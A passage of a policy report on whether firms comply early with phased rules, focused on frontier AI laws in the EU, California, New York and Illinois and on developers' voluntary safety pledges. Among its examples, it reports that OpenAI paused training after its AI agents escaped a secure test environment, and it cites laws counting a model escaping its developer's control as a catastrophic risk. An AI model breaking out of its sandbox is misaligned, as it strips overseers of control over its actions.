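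The credibility problem now applies to the 2027 deadline. If many manufacturers delay their cuts until then, they will have to make unusually large cuts in a single year and will have a strong case for more relief. They also have reason to hope for it, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed similar flexibility for the 2030 target.

### When more time can improve compliance

Supporters of these delays argue that a firm cannot comply properly with a duty that nobody has explained. Bitkom made this argument in July 2026 about the AI Act's transparency duties, which began to apply that August. Companies had two years' notice, but Bitkom said they had effectively no time to prepare because the main guidelines had only just appeared. BVDW, another German digital industry association, says companies can meet legal duties with certainty only when reliable technical and legal guidance exists.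 In the United States, one association warned that schools forced to hurry would comply superficially instead of making lasting improvements.

The argument for postponement is strongest when the authority's work is late. If a company builds a risk management system in 2026 and the standard that appears in 2027 requires a different one, early compliance will have cost money and achieved little. Postponing the duty then does not reward idleness, since even a diligent firm could not have finished. The official reasons for the delays differ on this point.

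| Postponed duty | Main official reason | Whose work was behind |
|---|---|---|
| US web accessibility | Too little staff and money, and less help from technology than expected | The regulated governments |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Missing standards, guidance and national authorities | Standards bodies and public authorities |
| EU deforestation law, second delay | Computer systems not ready | The Commission |

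The official reasons for postponing a deadline may be incomplete. The deforestation law had powerful opponents, and a computer problem is easier to admit than political pressure. Companies can also do part of what a law requires before any standard exists, such as listing their high-risk systems, recording what data they used to train them and deciding who is responsible for each.

More time alone has not been enough to get firms ready to comply. Most German online shops were not ready for the Accessibility Act after six years' notice, and many websites' consent notices still broke the GDPR long after its deadline. Neither date moved, so a credible deadline was not enough either. Believing that the date will hold seems to matter most for firms that already know about a duty and face a large, irreversible expense, such as a scrubber or a system for tracing cocoa.

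Postponing a deadline does particular harm when the decision comes late. BVDW welcomed the AI delay, but its first response complained that the conditional start date made planning harder and asked for a binding, predictable timetable. If legislators had settled the new dates in January 2026, companies could have stopped rushing for August and planned the work properly. But negotiators didn't reach a deal until May, and careful companies had to keep preparing for August until then.

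No one knows yet whether the extra time will improve compliance, because the new deadlines have not passed. The first test will be the deforestation law's deadline of 30 December 2026, if that date holds.

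## What AI companies did before their legal duties applied

The deadlines for frontier AI developers have so far held. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI in July 2026 but kept the dates for general-purpose models, and California's law took effect as planned in January 2026. These developers had been making public safety promises for two years before their first legal duties applied, so it is hard to tell how much of their conduct was a response to the law.

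### The duties and their dates

| Law | Enacted | Duties apply from | Fines possible from | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |

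The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. As enacted, the Act presumed that a model belonged to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

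The two American laws start at ten times that amount, 10²⁶ operations, and impose more duties on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes New York's law, under which large developers must register with the state and publish a safety framework explaining how they will manage catastrophic risks. Every frontier developer must publish transparency reports on its models and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A company with $400 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold would therefore have to make these reports but not publish a framework.

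The RAISE Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. An AI model must contribute in one of several ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, counts as a critical safety incident if it leads to death or injury.

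New York amended the act in 2026 to bring it closer to California's SB 53, which has similar thresholds and also requires frameworks and transparency reports. California generally gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York gives them three. New York's fines (listed in Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026) are small for these companies. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine companies up to 3%, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026).

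New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026. A week later, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has a similar law that starts in 2027. New York is already considering a second act, which would require independent audits and might limit the computing power that AI companies can use (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026).

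As of early December 2026, no federal law overrides these state laws, though members of Congress have drafted bills that would. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. In September, Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

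California, New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that these states let developers meet some state duties by following substantially equivalent federal standards. A developer that expects such standards therefore takes less risk in preparing early, since much of its work should count under either system.

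### Promises to the White House and at Seoul

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments included having testers attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), protecting unreleased model weights, and publishing what their models could and could not do.

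The United States had not enacted any such duties, so this was not early compliance. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. They may have been practising for rules they expected (anticipatory compliance), or they may equally have hoped to show that rules were unnecessary (forestalling).

The commitments were also narrower than they sounded. The first seven companies made them only for models more powerful than any then on the market, and the companies that joined in September made them for models more powerful than their own best. A company that released nothing stronger than its best existing model would have had nothing to test or report under them.

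At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from several countries signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. They promised to publish safety frameworks defining the level of risk they considered intolerable before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. These commitments went further than the White House commitments because they included a specific document, a deadline and a condition for stopping.

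### How well companies kept their White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied whether companies kept their word. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They then scored each of the 16 companies on public evidence, giving 1 for an indicator if the company's own documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise.

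The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. If the 30 indicators count equally, those scores correspond to 25 and 4 indicators. The six highest scorers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which each scored at least 60% and all belonged to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Apple scored low partly because it had signed only five months before the cut-off, whereas the first seven companies had had seventeen months.

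Companies did worst in the study on protecting model weights, averaging 17% across three indicators. Eleven of the 16 companies earned no points. This is also one of the most important areas, since anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards.

The security scores probably understate what companies were doing, because they measure only what companies disclosed. A company that protected its model weights but disclosed nothing would score the same as one that left them unprotected. Companies had promised to protect their weights but not to publish how, and describing the defences in detail might help an attacker. Some of the signatories also mostly use other companies' models, so they have few weights of their own to protect.

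The scores are generous in other ways. A company gets credit on an indicator for doing even a little. Seven of the 30 indicators concern public reporting and only three concern weight security, so under equal weighting a company that did nothing to secure its model weights could still score 90%.

The scores also cannot show that the promises changed anything. Wang and colleagues used an AI search tool to look for evidence of what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, six months before anyone signed. A company could therefore earn a point for something it did before making the promise. The researchers recommend that companies report publicly after making such commitments, partly so that outsiders can see what the companies would have done anyway.

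Because the score stops in December 2024, it also cannot show whether companies relaxed their efforts after January 2025, when a new president revoked the previous administration's executive order on AI, though not the voluntary commitments. If companies had been trying to forestall federal rules, that was when they had most reason to relax.

### The AI Pact

The AI Pact is the EU's scheme for early compliance with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) announced the first signatories on 25 September 2024, eight weeks after the Act entered into force. Each made three core pledges:

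- to adopt an AI governance strategy and work towards future compliance
- to identify systems that the Act would probably classify as high-risk
- to teach staff about AI

More than half pledged something further, such as human oversight or labels on deepfakes.

heise online's *Preparing for AI Act* counted about 115 companies at the launch, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It found OpenAI's presence surprising, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had warned loudly against overregulation the year before. Apple was absent, as were Meta, Anthropic and Mistral. Meta said it was still considering whether to join. None of the four appears on the European Commission's later list, which has more than 230 names, and neither does Elon Musk's xAI.

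The pledges are not legally binding and mainly involve preparation. A company could write a strategy and list its high-risk systems without meeting any of the duties that apply to those systems. The pledge to teach staff comes closest to a legal duty, and that duty began to apply in February 2025, only four months after the launch.

The European Commission's *AI Pact marks one year of progress on trustworthy AI in Europe* (2025) reported that all signatories had begun internal processes to keep their pledges. The Commission had received 105 progress reports, and companies that joined later had a year from joining to send theirs. If most of the 105 came from the original group, nearly all of that group reported. But the companies were describing their own progress, and starting a process is modest progress for a year.

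Still, the reports give some idea of how companies prepare early. Many adapted tools they had built for the GDPR, which made the new work cheaper. Some sped up their timetables after talking to other members, which is consistent with firms responding to their peers. Companies also complained that standards and guidance were arriving too slowly.

The Commission says this feedback, including what companies told it about the cost of complying, contributed to its proposal to simplify the AI Act. That package later postponed the high-risk duties. Some of the companies that prepared early for the AI Act may have helped to loosen it, whereas the cocoa and coffee buyers who had prepared for the EU's deforestation law fought to keep its deadline. The Commission does not say which companies asked for what.

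The pact is weak evidence that frontier developers complied early. Its three core pledges concern high-risk systems and staff training, not the duties for general-purpose models. OpenAI could keep all three without doing anything about its training data or the risks of its strongest model.

### Who signed the code of practice

The code of practice for general-purpose models follows the legal duties more closely. Independent experts drafted it in a process with nearly 1,000 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, 23 days before the duties applied. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models.

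Providers can choose whether to sign the code, but the legal duties it covers are mandatory. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a provider that signs can demonstrate compliance by following the code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A provider that does not sign has to demonstrate compliance some other way. In its *General FAQ*, the Commission asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 so that its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, would know before the duties applied which providers intended to follow the code.

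Euronews reported the first signatories on 1 August in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). The table compares how well-known companies responded to each scheme.

| Company | White House commitments | AI Pact | Code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Signed in full |
| Anthropic | Signed | Did not sign | Signed in full |
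| Mistral | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed in full |
| xAI | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Signed | Did not sign | Refused |
| Apple | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign |

A company's record on one scheme does not reliably predict its record on the next. Anthropic and Mistral stayed out of the pact but later signed the whole code. Meta signed the White House commitments and was among the six highest scorers, but it refused to sign the code, which a regulator would use to judge the company.

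Most companies that signed the EU's AI Code of Practice gave practical reasons. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that OpenAI saw the code as a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company would probably sign and welcomed the chance to deal directly with the AI Office, in remarks that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced. Google signed while warning that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences (The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025)).

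Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that signed the code could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Signatories also belong to a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code, so they have a say in its interpretation.

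xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and called the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Kroet (2025) also quotes Kaplan as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Meta's refusal does not mean that it broke the law, only that it had to show compliance without the code's help.

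Mistral joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act. After the Commission declined, Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Banks above the Basel cap on mortgage servicing rights similarly lobbied against the cap while preparing for it.

The European Commission's list has since shrunk from 28 full signatories in an earlier version to 21 in a later one. Eight small organisations left and one joined, while every large developer stayed. Some of those that left may never have offered a general-purpose model of their own, in which case they had little to comply with.

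A company that signed the code on 1 August 2025 made a promise only one day before the duty applied, so signing was not really early compliance either. Developers that signed in full either did most of what the code required already or expected to catch up later, because nobody could have built a new safety programme in the 23 days after it appeared. Drafts had circulated for months, which gave companies that read them closely more time to prepare.

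### A year of duties without fines

From August 2025 to August 2026, the duties were binding but the European Commission could not fine anyone. The Commission's publication *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says most providers of the most advanced models had signed the code and were implementing it. The AI Office received information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which were meant to improve how providers assess and reduce risks. This purpose suggests that at least some providers still had room to improve.

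The Commission said that the dialogues, an important part of its approach, would continue after it gained new powers in August 2026. These powers let it demand information and access to models, require providers to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect.

Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expected providers to have used the year to check whether the rules covered them, draft their documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the code or follow its chapters in another way. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so it has seen the process but also sells help with it.

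The year tested whether companies comply when they cannot be fined. Outsiders know mostly that large developers signed the Code of Practice and talked to the supervisor, which could reflect either real improvement or just good paperwork. Companies cannot be fined over older models until August 2027, according to *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025).

Companies may also have judged that enforcement would be light. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the group Pour Demain found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

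### Laws that wrote down existing practice

If legislators copy what leading companies already do, those companies will appear to comply early even though the law changed nothing for them. Comparing the legal duties with the companies' earlier promises gives an idea of how much legislators copied.

| Duty | What companies had already done or promised | What the law adds |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework (California and New York) | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one by May 2024, and sixteen companies promised one at Seoul | Fines, and coverage of large developers that never promised one |
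| Publish a report on a new model (California and New York) | White House signatories promised to report capabilities, limits and safety tests | Coverage of every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (New York) | White House signatories promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments | A deadline, a legal definition and an office that receives the reports |
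| Adopt a copyright policy and summarise training content (EU) | Nothing comparable in the White House commitments | Almost all of it |

The first duty is the clearest case of the law copying company practice. Anthropic published its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023, two years before California enacted SB 53 and months before SB 1047, a stricter California bill introduced in February 2024 and vetoed that September. SB 53 cannot have caused these frameworks, though a general expectation of regulation may have encouraged them. By 2023 the AI Act was in its third year of negotiation, and several companies had just made promises to the White House.

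California gave developers three months between SB 53's enactment and its application, compared with two years for the GDPR. Such a short wait is practical only if the main companies already have most of the required documents.

The copying went less far for incident reports. Telling a government about a dangerous capability when the company chooses is much easier than reporting an accident within three days. To meet that deadline, a company needs staff who can recognise an incident, decide whether it meets the definition and tell the state, even at weekends. The state's public records law does not cover the reports, so a company that does this well will get little public credit.

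xAI rejected the EU package's new copyright duties but accepted its safety chapter, which resembles what xAI and other companies had promised at Seoul. This fits the idea that companies readily sign up to what they already do or have promised. xAI's choice could also reflect the money at stake, because copyright rules may limit what a developer can train on.

A law that copies existing practice can still have an effect. Suppose four of five large developers already publish frameworks, and a new law requires all five to do so. The law produces only one new framework, but the fifth developer may be the careless one, and the other four can no longer legally stop publishing. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the state laws partly because they hold developers to safety commitments.

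Existing practice will also complicate any study of New York's law. A developer that published a framework for California in January 2026 will seem to have met much of New York's framework duty a year early, without having done anything for New York. Registration is a better measure of early compliance because it is specific to New York. A developer that registered on the first possible day was about seven weeks early.

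### When companies take a promise back

Some of the practices that these laws codified have since changed. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it removed its commitments to pause even if its competitors did not.

The commitment had always been vulnerable to competition. Developers can pause without falling behind if they all do it, but one that pauses alone loses customers and researchers, and another developer releases the dangerous model anyway. OpenAI had allowed for this in April 2025, when it wrote in its revised *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. By 2026 a developer had little reason to expect the others to pause.

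SB 53 had been in force for about eight weeks when Anthropic made the change, and did not prevent it. California requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, but leaves much of the content to them. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. So if a company deletes a promise from its framework, the law no longer requires the company to keep it.

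Laws of this kind stop a developer from quietly ignoring its own policy and require it to explain why if it weakens the policy. But the developer can still make the policy less strict than it was when legislators decided to rely on it. A legislature that wanted to keep a particular promise, such as the promise to pause, would have to write it into the law.

These promises are also weaker signals because a company that can rewrite a pledge when circumstances change has kept most of its freedom to cancel it. Investors and regulators should therefore give such pledges less weight. Anthropic may still have been sincere in 2023, since a careful company might make a promise in good faith and drop it once it saw what it would have to give up to keep it.

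### What people in AI companies say about their motives

Companies' public statements are a poor guide to why they act, so interviews with staff are useful, but few exist. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people from 13 companies between July and September 2023. The companies were in fields such as finance, healthcare and entertainment. All the interviewees had some insight into how their company set priorities for responsible AI, a term the researchers used for issues such as fairness and bias.

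All 16 named fear of bad press as a major motive. Several kept lists of other companies' public failures to persuade their managers. Thirteen mentioned customers, who mattered most in finance and healthcare. Regulation was also among the strongest motives. Companies worried about losing lawsuits, and about what even a weak lawsuit might reveal once lawyers could demand internal documents.

Good press, by contrast, hardly motivated anyone, with one notable exception, an organisation that had won a public ethics award and wanted to live up to it. This fits poorly with the signalling explanation, in which companies act early because outsiders will reward them. These companies were mainly trying to avoid becoming the next bad example, and a company can do that by fixing problems just before a journalist or regulator is likely to look.

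One participant's company did responsible AI work and kept it secret, because any public claim might attract criticism. Such a company would score badly in the White House study, which counted only what companies had published. Some early compliance may go unreported for the same reason.

The interviews are limited evidence about frontier developers. The researchers recruited participants through their own contacts and social media, and asked more about bias than about catastrophic risk. Most participants worked at companies that use algorithms in some other business. A frontier developer gets more press attention than a hospital software firm, and it can gain more from being first to release a stronger model. One participant said that generative AI had made more people aware of the risks but "mostly pushed the innovation impulse".

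More recent evidence on preparation for the AI Act also comes from ordinary businesses. For *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), Lai, Giesselbach and colleagues interviewed ten experts, five of them academics, and surveyed 15 people who work on AI projects, mostly in German, in early 2026. Participants regarded the Act as highly relevant, but their organisations often had no systematic way to turn its duties into project requirements or keep evidence of having met them. The high-risk duties were then still due in August, about five months away, and many of these organisations did not have the means to meet them. With only 15 responses, the survey is too small to show how common this was.

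## What the record predicts for phased frontier AI laws

Frontier AI developers will probably comply early with duties to produce documents, and late with duties that delay their models or let outsiders inspect them. This forecast, like the others below, is inferred from other industries and from about three years of AI companies' conduct. There is almost no direct evidence on the new laws. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) judged it too early to assess how transparency requirements would affect companies' handling of risk.

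### Which duties should come early

The four explanations often predict different timing for the same duty.

| Duty | Cost | Coordination | Reputation | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published frameworks and model documentation | Early, because most developers have them already | Early, once most rivals publish | Early, because outsiders can see them | Early, to give legislators a model |
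| Channels for reporting incidents | Just before the deadline | Just before the deadline | Late, because the reports are confidential | No clear prediction |
| Security of model weights | Early start, late finish | No clear prediction | Late, because outsiders cannot see it | No clear prediction |
| Outside audits | Late, until auditors have a settled method | Late, unless customers ask | Early among the most careful developers | Early, to shape the method |
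| Limits on release | Late | Only if rivals accept the same limits | Early after a public incident | Early while legislators are deciding |

All four explanations predict early frameworks, so an early framework is weak evidence of a developer's motive. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies. Many of the studies found that companies wrote internal policies, created jobs and set budgets because they expected regulation, before anyone could enforce it. The review also warns that these steps can become symbolic compliance if they do not affect which products a company releases.

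The cost and reputation explanations make different predictions about security. Protecting model weights against a capable thief may require new hardware and staff checks, so a developer facing a strict standard in two years should start now. It also has its own reason to protect the weights, which are among its most valuable property. But security earns little public credit, and companies scored worst on it in the White House study. The state laws mostly require developers to describe their security. In Illinois, a large developer's framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers can publish that description long before their security is strong.

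Outside audits are a better test of whether developers comply early to signal that they are careful. An early audit could be a good signal because auditing costs a careful developer less than a careless one, which has more to fix and hide. If cost matters more than signalling, developers will wait, because nobody has settled how to audit a frontier developer. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, a 2026 position paper, argues that testing how a model behaves is not enough to verify what the laws ask developers to show.

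Illinois will provide evidence of whether frontier AI developers comply early. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections start on 1 January 2027, and that framework and audit duties start a year later. By then, developers will have published frameworks for California for two years, so publishing one early for Illinois will not be evidence of early compliance. An early audit will be, because neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. A developer that commissions one against the Illinois rules before 2028 will have done so before any of the three states required it.

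Firms will probably comply with limits on release last. Suppose a new model would bring in $200 million a month. Holding it back for three months would cost $600 million, while New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. Competition also discourages delay. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

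Developers sometimes pause training on their own after something goes wrong. In September 2026, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its AI agents had escaped a secure test environment. The pause fits the reputation explanation, though OpenAI may have needed time to fix the problem.

### Which developers should lead

If cost alone decides who complies early, the largest developers should be first. A compliance programme that cost $5 million a year would take up 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million and 0.05% for one with $10 billion. If reputation is the main motive, the first should instead be developers that sell to cautious customers such as banks, or that need investors' trust. If the motive is political influence, they should be developers that already meet a rule their competitors would find expensive.

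For Anthropic, all three predict early compliance. It has published a framework since 2023, sells to businesses, and was pitching investors on a very large share offering in October 2026. If it commissions the first Illinois audit, observers will learn little about which of the three mattered. Meta's choice would be more informative, because Meta can easily afford to comply but refused to sign the EU's code of practice. If it also waits until 2028 for an audit, a large budget is not enough to make a developer comply early.

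The last companies to comply will probably be those that have only just grown large enough for the law to cover them. Illinois requires audits from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Today's large developers have about a year and a half to prepare, while a company that first qualifies in March 2029 will have until June. Deng and colleagues found that start-ups already struggle more than large technology companies to find time and support for this kind of work. A growing company would benefit from preparing before it qualifies, but it may not know when that will be.

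### What should happen near each date

Firms will probably leave quick, inexpensive work until just before a law applies, as they did with privacy policy updates before the GDPR. New York's registration is this kind of work, so time and money alone give large developers no reason to register weeks before the January deadline. Preparing to report incidents within 72 hours takes longer, but months at most, so developers can also leave that until late in the year.

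Enforcement dates should matter less than the first sign of how an authority will use its powers. Only the state can enforce the Illinois and New York laws, which expressly bar private lawsuits, according to Wilson Sonsini. A developer's risk therefore depends heavily on the priorities of a few officials. Developers will learn more about those priorities from the first investigation than from the enforcement dates, just as power plant owners in Florida and Texas learned from the 2008 court ruling that they should start installing scrubbers.

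Summaries of training data are likely to stay vague even after the deadline. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that enforcement is too weak to ensure full compliance. California's separate law on training data caps the civil penalty at $2,500 per violation. A detailed summary could also help copyright owners sue, so a developer may lose more by complying fully than by being vague. Developers have a stronger reason to be specific in the EU, where fines are much larger.

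### How well the earlier cases transfer

Frontier developers most resemble the banks under Basel III, which were also few, rich and closely watched. Most of those banks met the main standard years early. The German online shops are a poor comparison because many of their owners may not have known about the duty, whereas frontier developers know about these laws and helped to draft or fight some of them.

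Basel III gave investors one number with which to compare banks, but frontier AI has no such number for safety. Regulators can measure a model's size by the computing power behind it. The EU's guidelines let a developer estimate that figure by any method accurate to within 30%, according to Mayer Brown (2025). A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations might therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, just above the threshold where the EU's strictest duties begin. Even a perfect estimate would show only which duties apply, not how safe the model is.

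Frontier AI also changes much faster than banking or car-making. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024 and four successors (Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7, Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) by November 2025, an average of one every five months. At that pace, a two-year delay between a law's enactment and its application would cover almost five releases.

The number of AI model generations a two-year delay covers depends on what counts as a generation. If only whole version numbers count, it covers fewer than two, since Anthropic took 14 months to go from Claude 3 to Claude 4. A carmaker that redesigns a car every five years would still get through far less in two years, under half a redesign cycle.

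Frequent releases make early compliance easier in one way, because a developer soon has a new product to build a safeguard into. They also make some kinds of early compliance more expensive, because work such as documentation must be repeated for each model, whereas a scrubber works for decades. If documenting a model to the legal standard costs $1 million, a developer that starts two years early will spend $4 million to $5 million on four or five models before the law requires any documentation. Training staff to handle incidents, by contrast, is useful for every later model. Developers will therefore probably comply earlier with duties that apply to the company than with duties that apply to each model.

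Speed also makes shallow compliance more likely. In the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, staff often said that product deadlines left time only for surface-level tests. A developer in a close race may publish its framework early but still rush the evaluations it describes.

The research on AI companies is a weak guide to frontier developers. About two-thirds of the 161 studies used interviews, only two used controlled experiments, and most concerned older kinds of AI. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study how companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic work. For frameworks and disclosures, I therefore put more weight on the banking evidence. For limits on release, I put very little weight on any earlier case, because none of the earlier laws required a company to hold back its best product while its rivals sold theirs.

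### Exemptions for older models

The EU gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on its market before 2 August 2025. In principle, this rewards early release in the same way that new emissions standards rewarded buying a truck built before they applied. The provider of a model released on 1 August 2025 got two more years to comply than the provider of one released a day later.

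The reward for acting before the deadline is smaller for AI, because models go out of date quickly. A truck bought before the deadline can earn money for many years. If a developer replaces its best model every five months, one released in July 2025 would be its best only until December. Developers would also want to release models quickly even without a deadline, to stay ahead of each other.

Two releases from that week suggest the exemption had little influence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. If the extra two years had mattered much, both companies could have tried to launch a week earlier. Opus 4.1 is the weaker example because Anthropic might treat it as an update of a model it had released in May. A proper test would count all releases over several months and look for a surge before the cut-off and a gap after it.

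The exemption is worth more for models that stay in use, such as those with downloadable weights, which people can go on using for years. It is also worth more to developers that cannot fully document their training data. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that the Commission recognised some providers would struggle to bring older models into line, and that its guidelines do not always require them to retrain those models.

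A company that changes someone else's model enough to become a provider itself has to document only its own changes, according to Mayer Brown. That is reasonable, since the company may know little about the original training, but it also means that new products can still be built on an old, poorly documented model.

The 2027 deadline may matter less than it seems for models that developers run on their own computers. By then, any exempt model will be at least two years old and, at the recent pace, about five releases behind. Many developers will find it cheaper to withdraw such a model from the EU than to document it.

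### The antitrust risk of acting together

A developer loses less by moving early if its rivals do the same, but US law restricts how competitors can coordinate this. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow the improvement of their products. The plaintiffs want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

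The dispute began six days earlier, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. The heads of the other companies responded favourably, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said they did not need to wait for a waiver before starting work. OpenAI's policy chief then confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

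*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on these public statements and contains no internal documents. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk. These are allegations, and a court may decide that endorsing an essay does not amount to entering an agreement. But the case already gives companies a reason to say less in public about working together.

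The possible damages are large compared with the fines for breaking the new AI laws. Suppose a court found that a slowdown had cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months. Their total loss would be $240 million, and the companies would owe $720 million because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. A 5% chance of that outcome has an expected cost of $36 million, while the fine for a first violation of New York's law is at most $1 million.

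The lawsuit does not threaten a developer that complies early by itself. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking the government for regulation. A legal deadline can therefore make every competitor move at once, which a private agreement cannot safely do. If developers really want to slow down together, the lawsuit should make them lobby harder for a legal duty.

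Officials may not believe companies that ask for safety rules. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that want both more safety rules and an antitrust exemption. The administration sees the exemption request as an attempt to keep out competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) also call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. This is the theory of raising rivals' costs, and it is plausible because large developers already have a lead. But the theory does not show that their safety concerns are false, and Stan notes that even the lawsuit does not claim that.

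Companies may not need an antitrust exemption to do some of this work. Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Department of Justice says in advance whether it would challenge a plan. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

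One of the Chamber's experts doubted that agencies could lawfully weigh safety against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court case. In that case, a society of professional engineers had banned competitive bidding and argued that the ban protected the public from unsafe work, but the Court rejected this defence. Sharing test methods is therefore much legally safer for developers than agreeing on when to release a model.

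### The risk in public safety claims

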